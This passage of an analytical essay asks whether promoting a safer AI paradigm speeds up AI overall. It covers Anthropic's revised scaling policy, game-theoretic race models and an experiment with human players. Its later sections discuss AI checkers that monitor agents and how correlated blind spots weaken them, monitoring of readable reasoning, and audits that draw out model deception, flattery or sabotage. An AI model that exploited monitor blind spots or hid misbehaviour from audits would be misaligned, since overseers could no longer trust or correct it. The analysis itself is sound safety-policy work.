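The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concluded that the two papers probably wouldn't bring powerful AI much closer, because such architectures seemed unlikely to become the best available. Its author still took the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously afterwards. One commenter on the post said that interpretability had produced no real capability advance, let alone one that lasted as models grew. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts defends the field against the charge that it has achieved little, and counts better state space models among its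 successes.

Later models reused parts of Hyena, though it did not replace the Transformer. In late 2023 Together AI, a company that had worked with Hazy Research, released StripedHyena, which combines Hyena layers with parts of a Transformer. Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used that architecture for Evo, a model that reads and writes DNA sequences. Mamba, another state space model from late 2023, also drew on the induction-head work, and companies including AI21 Labs and Nvidia have since released language models that mix Mamba layers with attention.

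So the commenter's verdict now looks too dismissive. There is still no public sign that any of this work improved the most capable AI models, although leading companies rarely disclose their architectures. Fu and colleagues might also have found the weakness without Anthropic's help, since their second puzzle, associative recall, was already an established test.

A more general worry in the same discussion was that most uses of any new insight will be to improve capability, because capability is easier to improve than alignment and far more people work on it. Someone replied that this doesn't follow, because another way to make models more capable adds little if there are already many, whereas a single workable idea could be very valuable to alignment, which has almost none.

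The person who raised the worry recommended studying models' values in particular, since those findings would be less useful for anything else. This amounts to choosing research with low separability, but broader research is more likely to uncover problems nobody knew to look for.

### Anthropic and the frontier

Anthropic is the clearest example of a safety-minded group that has advanced the frontier of AI. Former OpenAI employees, including several who had led the work on GPT-3, founded it in 2021. It builds conventional models and isn't promoting a new paradigm, but it has faced the same choice that anyone promoting one would face if premise 3 is true.

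In its 2023 statement, Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on frontier models:

- the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level;
- some safety methods, including Constitutional AI and debate, work only on large models;
- researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow;
- if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models can produce convincing evidence of it.

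These are good reasons to have access to frontier models but weaker reasons to build better ones, because researchers can study models other companies have already made. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months. But outsiders can't repeat a closed model's training run with one change or ensure that a finding affects the next release.

Anthropic acknowledged that safety-motivated work might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said it generally didn't publish capability research, and that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research at first. It began to release Claude once the gap with public models had narrowed. The writer and researcher Andy Matuschak found the statement unpersuasive because it left out the strong incentives to accelerate that Anthropic's founders, funders and staff would face, and how the company's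 actions would affect other laboratories.

The company's restraint about releases did not last. In March 2024 it launched Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on most common benchmarks according to the company's own figures, and in 2025 it was one of the companies that took turns in the lead.

Suppose a company leads by 2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for half of the year and trails for the other half. The frontier is then 1 point higher on average than it would be without that company, which is about three and a half weeks of progress at 15 points a year. This rough estimate of the direct effect leaves out what rivals learn from the company's products and how hard they work to catch up. It also leaves out what the same staff would have done elsewhere, which would make the company's real effect smaller.

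Anthropic's main promise to limit this effect was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive justified the change by saying unilateral promises made no sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) explained that it couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to implement alone. The safeguards it had needed so far had come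 at a reasonable cost, so it was giving up the promise mainly in anticipation of harder cases.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs.

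Anthropic is therefore promising to use any lead it has for safety, but it isn't promising to fall behind its competitors. This is close to Hubinger's test of training competitiveness, which is whether a team could use a safer method without losing its lead. In a market where several companies keep overtaking one another, the promise may rarely apply. Under the policy, Anthropic would also strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

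An Anthropic employee, giving a personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the old policy had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that many people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. They can both be right, because anyone who joined or funded Anthropic because of its promise to pause was relying on something the company could withdraw when keeping it hurt the company. A promoter of a safer paradigm would also be tempted to drop its commitments in that situation.

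By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down. This did not satisfy Bengio, who published an open letter on 8 October in *Transformer*, an online publication about AI, urging researchers who put safety first to leave frontier companies. He argued that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with shipping the next model. He also rejected the claims that America must beat China and that each company must beat the others.

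Bengio conceded that people who stay at frontier companies have far more information and resources with which to do good. He also used the letter to recruit, telling readers that LawZero needs people like them. Still, unlike most ways of promoting a safer design, moving an engineer from a frontier company to LawZero takes some effort away from the old paradigm while adding to the new one. The benefit is small if the company quickly hires an equally good replacement, and could be negative if the replacement cares less about safety.

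### Would it have happened anyway?

Bengio's letter quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Their attitude rests on the claim that others would soon have made the same advance, which is a common reply to premise 4.

The reply does imply a limit on the harm, since a safety team that publishes a technique others would have found six months later gives the world at most six extra months of it. But the benefit is limited in the same way. One of Christiano's critics argued that if companies would have developed RLHF regardless, his work had achieved nothing. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that he thinks most work in science and engineering has its effect mainly in this way. His answer is a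 fair defence of the benefits, but it applies to the harms as well.

Early work on a safer design can help safety more than it advances AI in general. Christiano's team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, so safety researchers had several years to build on it. By the time it was worth a lot of money, other companies would have had a strong reason to develop it themselves.

Promoters of a new paradigm can't use this reply so easily. A safer design mainly needs promoting when others aren't about to build it, so any general advance it contains may be one that nobody else would have made for years. The reply works best when the parts that spread to other AI work are ordinary, such as a faster way to process data, and only their combination is new.

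Christiano's other argument concerns an overhang, a stock of unused potential that builds up while progress is slow. Suppose the largest training run costs $100 million when companies suddenly realise how valuable AI is and become willing to spend $10 billion. They could quickly scale up a hundredfold. If they had realised earlier and were already spending $5 billion, they could only double their spending. Christiano thinks that a slow build-up is safer and that most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. He estimates that the later jump cancels most of the benefit of slowing down now.

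One commenter replied that it would be better to slow down now and also not rush later, and doubted that more advanced AI would make safety work easier, since it would help reckless people too. The overhang argument also depends on what kind of progress comes early, because a product that uses chips already in data centres reduces unused potential, while one that persuades investors to build many more data centres may increase it.

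### A break-even rule

The rule *pB* > *C* from the start of the argument can now be more specific. Let *r*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if today's paradigm stays dominant and *r*ₛ the risk if the safer one displaces it. Without any promotion, the safer paradigm has some chance *p*₀ of winning anyway, and the total risk is

*p*₀*r*ₛ + (1 − *p*₀)*r*₀

Promotion raises the chance of displacement by *q*, but it also accelerates AI, which adds a risk *a*. The total becomes

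(*p*₀ + *q*)*r*ₛ + (1 − *p*₀ − *q*)*r*₀ + *a*

Subtracting the first total from the second leaves *a* − *q*(*r*₀ − *r*ₛ), so promotion lowers the risk if

*q*(*r*₀ − *r*ₛ) > *a*

The chance that the safer paradigm would have won anyway has dropped out. Promoters can take credit only for the chance they add.

In an invented case, the risk is 20% under today's paradigm and 5% under the safer one, and promotion adds 10% to the chance of displacement. The left side is 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 percentage points, so promotion is worthwhile only if the acceleration adds less than that. If it adds 50% to the chance of displacement, the limit rises to 7.5 points. The limit is much lower if the safer paradigm is only slightly safer:

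| Added chance of displacement | Most added risk allowed if the safer paradigm's risk is 5% | If it is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 points | 0.05 points |
| 10% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |

Separability can determine whether a project exceeds the limit. Suppose copying would add 2 points of risk if rivals could take the whole gain, and a higher frontier and new investment together add 0.8. At 25% separability, copying adds 0.5 points, and the total of 1.3 is under the limit of 1.5. At 50%, the total is 1.8, so the project does more harm than good.

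Nobody can measure most of these inputs. Serious researchers' estimates of the risk from today's paradigm range from almost nothing to near certainty. No full-scale safer paradigm exists to test, and LawZero can't calculate the two quantities in its bound. The added chance of displacement is hard to estimate because displacement would be a single future event with few good precedents.

The risk from acceleration is hard to estimate even afterwards. Christiano and Habryka both knew the history of ChatGPT well, but their estimates of how much it sped up AI differed by a factor of four to eight. Converting time into risk requires another guess. If each month of acceleration added 1 percentage point of risk, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks would fit within the 1.5-point limit, and Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would exceed it. If each month added 0.1 points, even 16 weeks would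 use up a quarter of the limit.

The rule also treats promotion as a single decision, but a promoter can stop partway. Buyers often reject a system that is well behind, so early capability work may add risk while barely raising the chance of displacement. Suppose the first half of a project adds 1 point of risk and raises that chance by only 2 percentage points. With the same 15-point difference between the paradigms, the higher chance of displacement lowers risk by 0.3 points, leaving a net increase of 0.7. The second half adds another point of risk but brings the system close to parity, so the chance of displacement is now 20 percentage points higher than before the project. The whole project therefore adds 2 points of risk and removes 3, for a net decrease of 1.

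Stopping halfway would be the worst choice in this case. A promoter who runs out of money at that point has accelerated AI in general and gained almost nothing from it. One who still has money has a good argument for continuing, but will find it just as convincing if parity is much further away than it looks.

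## How rivals respond when a safer competitor enters the race

The break-even rule includes what rivals copy from a safer design, but rivals may also change how much care they take. When a safer developer gets close to the leader, the leader might become more careful or start cutting corners. If it cuts corners, the entrant has added to the danger even if nobody copied anything. Economists and political scientists study these reactions with race models, games in which developers divide their effort between speed and safety while competing for a prize.

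### The basic race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, which leaves every team with nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. The variable *e* (for enmity) measures how much a team minds losing, and when it equals 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

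Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by *L*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − *L*, for an expected payoff of about *s* − *L*. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking has the higher expected payoff whenever *s* is greater than *L*/*e*, so *L*/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without losing the race.

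Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, its only rival's is 0.5, and *e* is 0.8. The leader's safety level is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. An entrant at 0.8 cuts the lead to 0.1 and the safety level to 0.125, which raises the chance of disaster to 87.5%. Extra teams tend to increase the risk because they make a close second place more likely. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the leader's average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

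The calculation looks bad for the safer entrant because it assumes that the entrant wants to win as much as anyone else. The *e* in the formula is the follower's enmity, because the leader cuts corners only as far as the follower would. If the entrant's enmity is 0.2, the leader can again choose 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. So an entrant that doesn't much mind losing does no harm, provided that the leader knows this. But promoters who hope to displace the current paradigm do mind losing, at least commercially.

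A close race can be safer than an uneven one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race between states that learn over time and choose between deploying now and waiting until they understand the technology better. In the model, when enmity is high, a capable state that is somewhat behind will gamble on a dangerous version because it can't win any other way. If it catches up, it has less reason to gamble and the shared risk falls. When enmity is moderate or the state is far behind, catching up raises the risk.

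The model has only two players, but by the same logic, a safer entrant could do harm by pushing the second-place developer into third, even if the leader didn't react.

### Performance, safety and the price of computing

In the basic model, a team's capability is a matter of luck. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy it. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

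*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

Here *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety, *A* and *B* are the developer's productivity at each, and α and β determine how quickly the returns diminish. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are *s* to 1, so *s* = 4 means an 80% chance. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves, so a high θ means a large safety tax.

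Cheaper computing lets developers buy more of both. If a developer doubles both amounts, *s* is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5, the multiplier is 1.19 when θ is 0.5, which would raise odds of 4 to 1 to about 4.8 to 1. When θ is 1.5, the multiplier is 0.84, and the same odds would fall to about 3.4 to 1. Jensen and colleagues find the same pattern in the equilibrium between identical developers, where cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if it is above.

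A subsidy to only one developer has a less consistent effect. When the safety tax is substantial, a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. A very large one makes it very unlikely, because the other developers can no longer compete and the subsidised one can afford to spend on safety. The benefit of a very large subsidy depends on the prize having a fixed size. If better performance were valuable in itself, the subsidised developer might keep spending on it after its rivals had given up.

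Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more safety-conscious developer isn't always the better choice. They consider two definitions of "safety-conscious". Under the first, a safety-conscious developer believes that *A* is low, meaning that safety is expensive. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival is wildly overconfident, it is better to subsidise the cautious developer. If the rival is only somewhat overconfident, subsidising the rival often does more good. When every developer can cause a disaster, even a huge difference in beliefs doesn't guarantee that the cautious developer is the better one to subsidise.

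Under the second definition, a safety-conscious developer considers a disaster worse than its rival does. For many values of the model's parameters, it is then better to subsidise the less cautious developer. Subsidising the cautious developer makes its rival cut back on safety to keep up, and the cautious developer may be unable to make up for that. If the less cautious developer gets the money instead, it has a little less need to cut back on safety, and the cautious developer won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

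So an entrant slightly more careful than the leader, with just enough support to become a threat, is in about the worst position. But every developer in the model wants the prize and values safety only because a disaster would spoil it. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that cared only about safety would behave differently. They checked their claims by solving many numerical cases rather than proving them, and developers in the model can't enter or leave the race.

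### When safety gets cheaper for everyone

Promoters of a safer design often hope that rivals will at least adopt its safety techniques. Jensen and colleagues vary the price of computing, not the productivity of safety work, but it is possible to solve their equations for the second as well. Take two identical developers with α and β at 0.5 and with θ, *B* and the price of computing at 1. Either can cause a disaster, which costs each of them half the value of the prize. A new technique then doubles *A* from 2 to 4 for both:

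| | Before | After, if spending stays the same | After, once both adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's spending on safety | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.056 |
| Each developer's spending on performance | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| Chance of no disaster | 64% | 79% | 71% |

The developers reduce their safety spending by an eighth and double their performance spending, which eliminates more than half of the possible improvement. Neither gains an advantage from the extra performance, since both have increased it. A disaster still becomes less likely, but anyone who judged the technique by testing it on an unchanged system would overrate it.

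In the model that Stafford and colleagues analyse, a safety improvement can increase the total risk by leading a state to deploy a powerful version of the technology that it would otherwise have held back. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements always reduce the total risk.

### One more competitor

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and an AI system is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect the outcome to be worse than nothing. Staying out wouldn't protect them from a disaster that a rival caused, so they may as well try to win.

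An additional firm therefore makes the race worse, but an entrant can improve it if rivals believe it will move slowly. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work, rivals should slow down when a firm convincingly commits to spending more on safety. A public project that put safety first could have the same effect. These results depend on rivals believing the commitment, and Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause shows how hard it is for a company under pressure to make a believable one.

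*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar model. Three labs each choose what share of their computing to spend on capability research during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. In the model, racing labs spend 50% of their computing on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

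Labs race because they have two incentives that a common rule would remove. Each counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and each can take the prize from the others by arriving first. With *N* labs, a lab will accept one more month of delay only if the delay lowers the hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival raises the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. In the baseline, discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points a month, the uncounted danger 0.5 and the contest 7.5. The total is about 8.3 points, compared with 0.25 under a common rule.

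The contest seems to be the main source of the avoidable risk, but its share depends on the order in which the causes are removed. If speed no longer helped to win the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If each lab first took into account all the danger it created, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would account for 39% of the total improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%, but it falls to 44% when Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

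None of these figures is an estimate of the real danger. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend 50% on research and then chose κ to produce that result. The comparisons between cases are more informative than the levels:

| Case | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 75% |
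| Four labs | 95% | 81% |
| Three labs, κ halved | 8% | 49% |
| Three labs, κ doubled | 95% | 81% |

Adding a fourth lab raises research to the maximum the model allows. But halving κ reduces the danger by more than the fourth lab increases it, so a safer entrant does much less harm in a market where latecomers can still win customers.

How close the entrant gets to the leader also affects how much the leader gains by speeding up. Under Gan's formula for winning the prize, a leader one year ahead of a single rival has a 71% chance. Finishing a month earlier would raise its expected payoff by about 1.5% by improving that chance, before counting the added danger. The gain rises to 2.1% if an entrant joins level with the rival, and to 2.4% if the entrant is level with the leader.

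Gan is less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about the effect of one lab's restraint. If one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what a common rule at the same level would achieve. If a lab restrains itself only slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps if it loses, where *N* is the number of labs. They speed up if it is less. The threshold is 3 with three labs and 8 with four, so the entrant's arrival makes rivals less likely to slow down.

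Labs in this model also respond to any safety gain by racing faster, which cancels part of it. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the gain.

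Gan finds that if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. This complicates the worry about rivals copying a safer design. But real publication is slower and less complete, so an entrant that shares its methods while its rivals keep theirs secret shouldn't expect the same result.

### When rivals can watch one another

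The labs in Gan's model choose their pace only once. In two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, firms can watch their rivals and react. In the first, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Only further development carries a risk of disaster, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm whose rival has stopped keeps going until the risk from continuing outweighs the proportional gain in profit.

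Under their assumptions, a more advanced rival never weakens a firm's incentive to continue and may strengthen it. Suppose two firms divide a fixed market, and each month of development improves a firm's odds of winning a customer by 4%. If the rival serves 20% of customers, another month raises the firm's profit by about 0.8%. If the two firms are equal, another month raises its profit by about 2%, so it will tolerate a monthly risk two and a half times as high.

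A race does less damage if each firm sees at once when the other stops, because one firm can then stop knowing that the other will soon follow, and the race ends at a predictable point. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, or if each thinks it too likely that the other would never stop under any circumstances, both may race until disaster strikes. An entrant with a well-earned reputation for restraint could therefore help. But at intermediate levels of trust, faster news can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

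Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the danger grows as teams know more about one another's capabilities. The teams they model choose a safety level only once, so a team can use what it knows to judge more precisely how far to cut corners on safety, but it can't reward a rival for slowing down. Frontier developers release models every few months and watch one another closely, which is closer to the situation Fudenberg and Koh describe, although developers can also hide what they have built.

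The second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows firms to pause and restart. A safety threshold rises steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and the risk of disaster begins when the more advanced firm passes it. Suppose profits would grow by 2% a month if both firms advanced at top speed, *g* is a quarter, and the risk is constant above the threshold. If both firms instead keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow by 0.5% a month. Racing together then pays better only if the monthly risk is below 1.5%, the difference between the two growth rates.

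At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. When the firms pace themselves, a follower still races to catch up, but the leader stops a chosen distance beyond the threshold and waits for safety or the follower to catch up. A safer entrant close behind doesn't force this leader to hurry. If the entrant's research also makes the threshold rise faster, pacing becomes easier to sustain.

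Secrecy makes it more tempting for a firm to break an understanding with its rival. If the firm can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, it can build a larger lead before the rival responds.

### An experiment with human players

Most of these results describe ideal decision-makers, and there is little evidence about how people behave in such races. The main experiment builds on a simpler family of games, in which players choose between Safe and Unsafe development. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) restates a result for a version where Unsafe development is *f* times as fast and a large prize is within reach. When the risk of a disaster is between 1 − 1/*f* and 1 − 1/(3*f*), everyone would do better if all played Safe, but Unsafe play tends to spread. At *f* = 1.5, that range runs from 33% to 78%.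 When the prize is distant, players may instead be more cautious than is good for them collectively.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play such a race in pairs. Each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice also increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

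The researchers had predicted that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and found no difference. A separate measure of players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, which they had not specified in advance:

- After a rival's Unsafe choice, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high as after a Safe one.
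- When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead went with 21% to 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. The result was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113).

The experiment's title relies on the second pattern, which is much weaker than the first and seems to disappear among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. In the analysis with the significant result, a larger lead was associated with slightly higher odds that these players would choose Unsafe again when their rival had just chosen Safe.

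A rival's Safe choice was associated with about 45% lower odds of an unsafe choice by the other player, and a lead one step smaller with odds about a third higher. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that a visibly careful rival close behind might make a leader more careful overall. But the experiment varied only the maximum risk. Players reached their positions through their own choices, and those who fell behind may have differed in other ways. Nobody faced a third competitor, and one player's setback did not harm the other. In the other models, firms have a reason to care how a rival behaves because a disaster harms them all, so the experiment provides little evidence about that part of the theory.

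### Safety as a choice of design

In nearly all of these models, a developer chooses how much computing power to devote to safety or how much to slow down, and more of either makes its system safer. A safer paradigm is different because it could provide a lot of safety for a fixed loss of capability, and the leader could adopt it too.

In the earlier example from the basic model, the leader is 0.1 ahead of an entrant with an enmity of 0.8. With ordinary precautions, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.125 and still win. Suppose the entrant has developed a design with a safety level of 0.9 that lowers a team's score by *k*, and the leader switches to it. To overtake the leader with the old design, a rival as capable as the entrant would have to choose a safety level just below *k* − 0.1. If the rival accepts defeat, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The leader can therefore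 switch and still win as long as *k* is no more than 0.28.

If the alignment tax, including any delay while the leader switches, is below that limit, the entrant raises the leader's safety level from 0.5 to 0.9. If the tax is above the limit, the leader keeps the old design and cuts its precautions to 0.125. Whether a close, safer rival helps or harms in this model therefore depends mainly on the size of the tax.

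The calculation also assumes that everyone knows how safe the new design is. If the follower thought its safety level was only 0.3, it would expect just 0.06 from accepting defeat, and the largest penalty the leader could bear would fall from 0.28 to 0.16. A leader with the same doubts would have less reason to switch. LawZero can't yet calculate how safe its Scientist AI design would be, so a leader considering it today would have to rely largely on argument.

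## Strategies that do not need the safer design to win the market

A promoter who isn't competing with the leading developer gives it no new reason to cut corners. Five strategies would put a safer design to use without winning the market first, and each of them rejects one of the four premises:

| Strategy | Premise it rejects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the safer system as a checker for today's agents | A safer paradigm has to displace its rival | It works alongside the rival |
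| Build its safety property into today's systems | A safer paradigm has to displace its rival | The rival adopts the property |
| Start with buyers who need assurance | Buyers choose mainly on capability and cost | Some buyers lose too much when a system fails |
| Use it inside laboratories for alignment research | Buyers choose mainly on capability and cost | The laboratory isn't selling it |
| Prove it at small scale and let others enlarge it | Parity requires the promoter to do frontier work | Small models are enough for a first test |

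### A checker for other companies' systems

Suppose an agent proposes to run a command on a company's server. A checker built on the safer design estimates the chance that the command will do harm, and the software runs it only if the estimate is low enough. The checker only has to be good at spotting harm, not at doing the agent's job, so the safer design could be useful even if its rival kept the whole market.

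LawZero intends to start with the guardrail version of Scientist AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said companies are much more likely to adopt an add-on than a design that needs a large investment. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told The Logic she could see the organisation working with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, and perhaps eventually having its own model. LawZero has no finished product yet. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

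It is not settled how capable the checker must be. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that when LawZero launched in 2025, Bengio said the checker had to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He later thought it could work with less computing power. If his earlier view is right, premise 2 does not apply to this strategy, but premise 3 still does, because whoever builds the checker has to keep up with the frontier.

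A checker as large as the agent roughly doubles the computing cost if it examines every action. A company could save money by having a small model screen the actions first. If the small model adds 2% to the cost of running the agent and passes the most suspicious 10% of actions to the large checker, the total cost rises by about 12%. At the price elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated, a seller who raised prices by 12% would lose about 12% of its usage, and one who doubled them would lose 54%. They estimated it from small daily price changes, so the 54% is very rough, but the cheaper arrangement is clearly much easier to sell. However, the large checker can't catch harmful actions that the small model misses. The company also has to pay to train the large checker, no matter how rarely it runs.

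Companies already use AI to monitor AI, sometimes with the same model in both roles. As far as Wiblin could tell, Anthropic had tried several models as monitors for its model Mythos and settled on Mythos itself because it was smarter. He pointed out that it is contradictory to trust a model to monitor itself when you don't trust it as an agent. He thought even a much less intelligent monitor might be worth having if it were built very differently.

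Suppose one checker misses 10% of harmful actions and another misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 2%. If everything that gets past the better checker also gets past the weaker one, the pair still misses 10%. Two models with similar training are probably closer to the second case. This is a good reason to want a checker from a different paradigm, even if that paradigm hasn't reached parity with conventional models. But LawZero may make its early guardrail by fine-tuning an existing open-weight model, which would probably keep some of the blind spots of conventional training.

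This strategy leaves the dominant paradigm in place and may even help it spread faster. The Logic reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI, and that KPMG Canada's head of AI research sees a widening gap in trust. A convincing checker would remove some of that reluctance. If it blocked 99% of harmful actions and customers responded by giving agents 100 times as much risky work, as many harmful actions would get through as before. Bengio accepts that a guardrail isn't the full answer, but he hopes it will reduce the risk enough to allow more time for the agentic version of Scientist AI.

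### Building the property into today's systems

Developers of conventional models could also adopt whatever made the alternative attractive. If that is readable reasoning, their models already have it, and they only have to preserve it. In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a joint paper on this. They urged developers to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider those results when deciding how to train models and which ones to release. The paper was advice from individuals and didn't bind their employers.

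Keeping reasoning readable is only a minor disadvantage in the small models that researchers have compared so far, so a company can easily promise to do it. That promise is less informative about what the company would do if latent reasoning became far more efficient or capable. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it expected harder cases later, even though keeping the promise had not yet become very burdensome.

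The strategy needs no promises if the safety property makes money. An "alignment windfall" is an investment that a company expects both to help align very advanced AI and to raise its profits within 3 to 12 months. One proposed example comes from Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant. The assistant divides research tasks into steps modelled on systematic reviews, which are surveys of the evidence that follow a fixed procedure. Because the steps are small and separate, people can supervise each one. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the results, so they want a process they can check. The windfall lasts only while dividing up the work gives better results than giving the whole task to a stronger model.

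Supporters of this idea think companies overlook windfalls. Start-ups mostly look for the next small improvement, and a company that finds a windfall has a reason to keep it secret. Publicising windfalls could change what companies build without asking them to give up profit. The example of Elicit comes from Elicit itself, which has an obvious interest in the argument.

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, has made a similar case to politicians in Washington. It argues that some alignment work has a "negative tax", meaning that it improves the product, because the model more reliably does what people want. Its main example is RLHF, which leading developers use because they couldn't compete without it. AE Studio compares alignment to solar panels, whose price fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and expects early investment to make alignment cheaper too. It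 doesn't claim that every technique will pay for itself.

RLHF is also the best-known case of capability spillover, because safety work that makes AI sell better brings money and users into the industry. Habryka objected to this effect. The more money such work brings in, the more likely premise 4 is to be true. One reader of AE Studio's argument raised a related problem with subsidizing alignment research: companies could relabel ordinary capability work as safety work, and the government might not be able to tell.

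Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has already improved alignment. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor in which one model tries to draw out deception, flattery or sabotage from another in long, realistic scenarios, and a separate model scores the result. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell sharply during 2025 even as capabilities rose. Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with significant progress, but not xAI, which is awkward for his argument because xAI faced the same competition. He also concedes that the trend may not hold for much more capable systems.

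The main reply is that commercial pressure leads companies to fix only the faults that somebody can see. Suppose a model has 100 kinds of bad behaviour, and an audit can detect 80 of them. The company removes 95% of those 80, so the audit now finds 4. The audit's count has fallen by 95%, but 24 kinds of bad behaviour remain, including 20 that the audit cannot detect.

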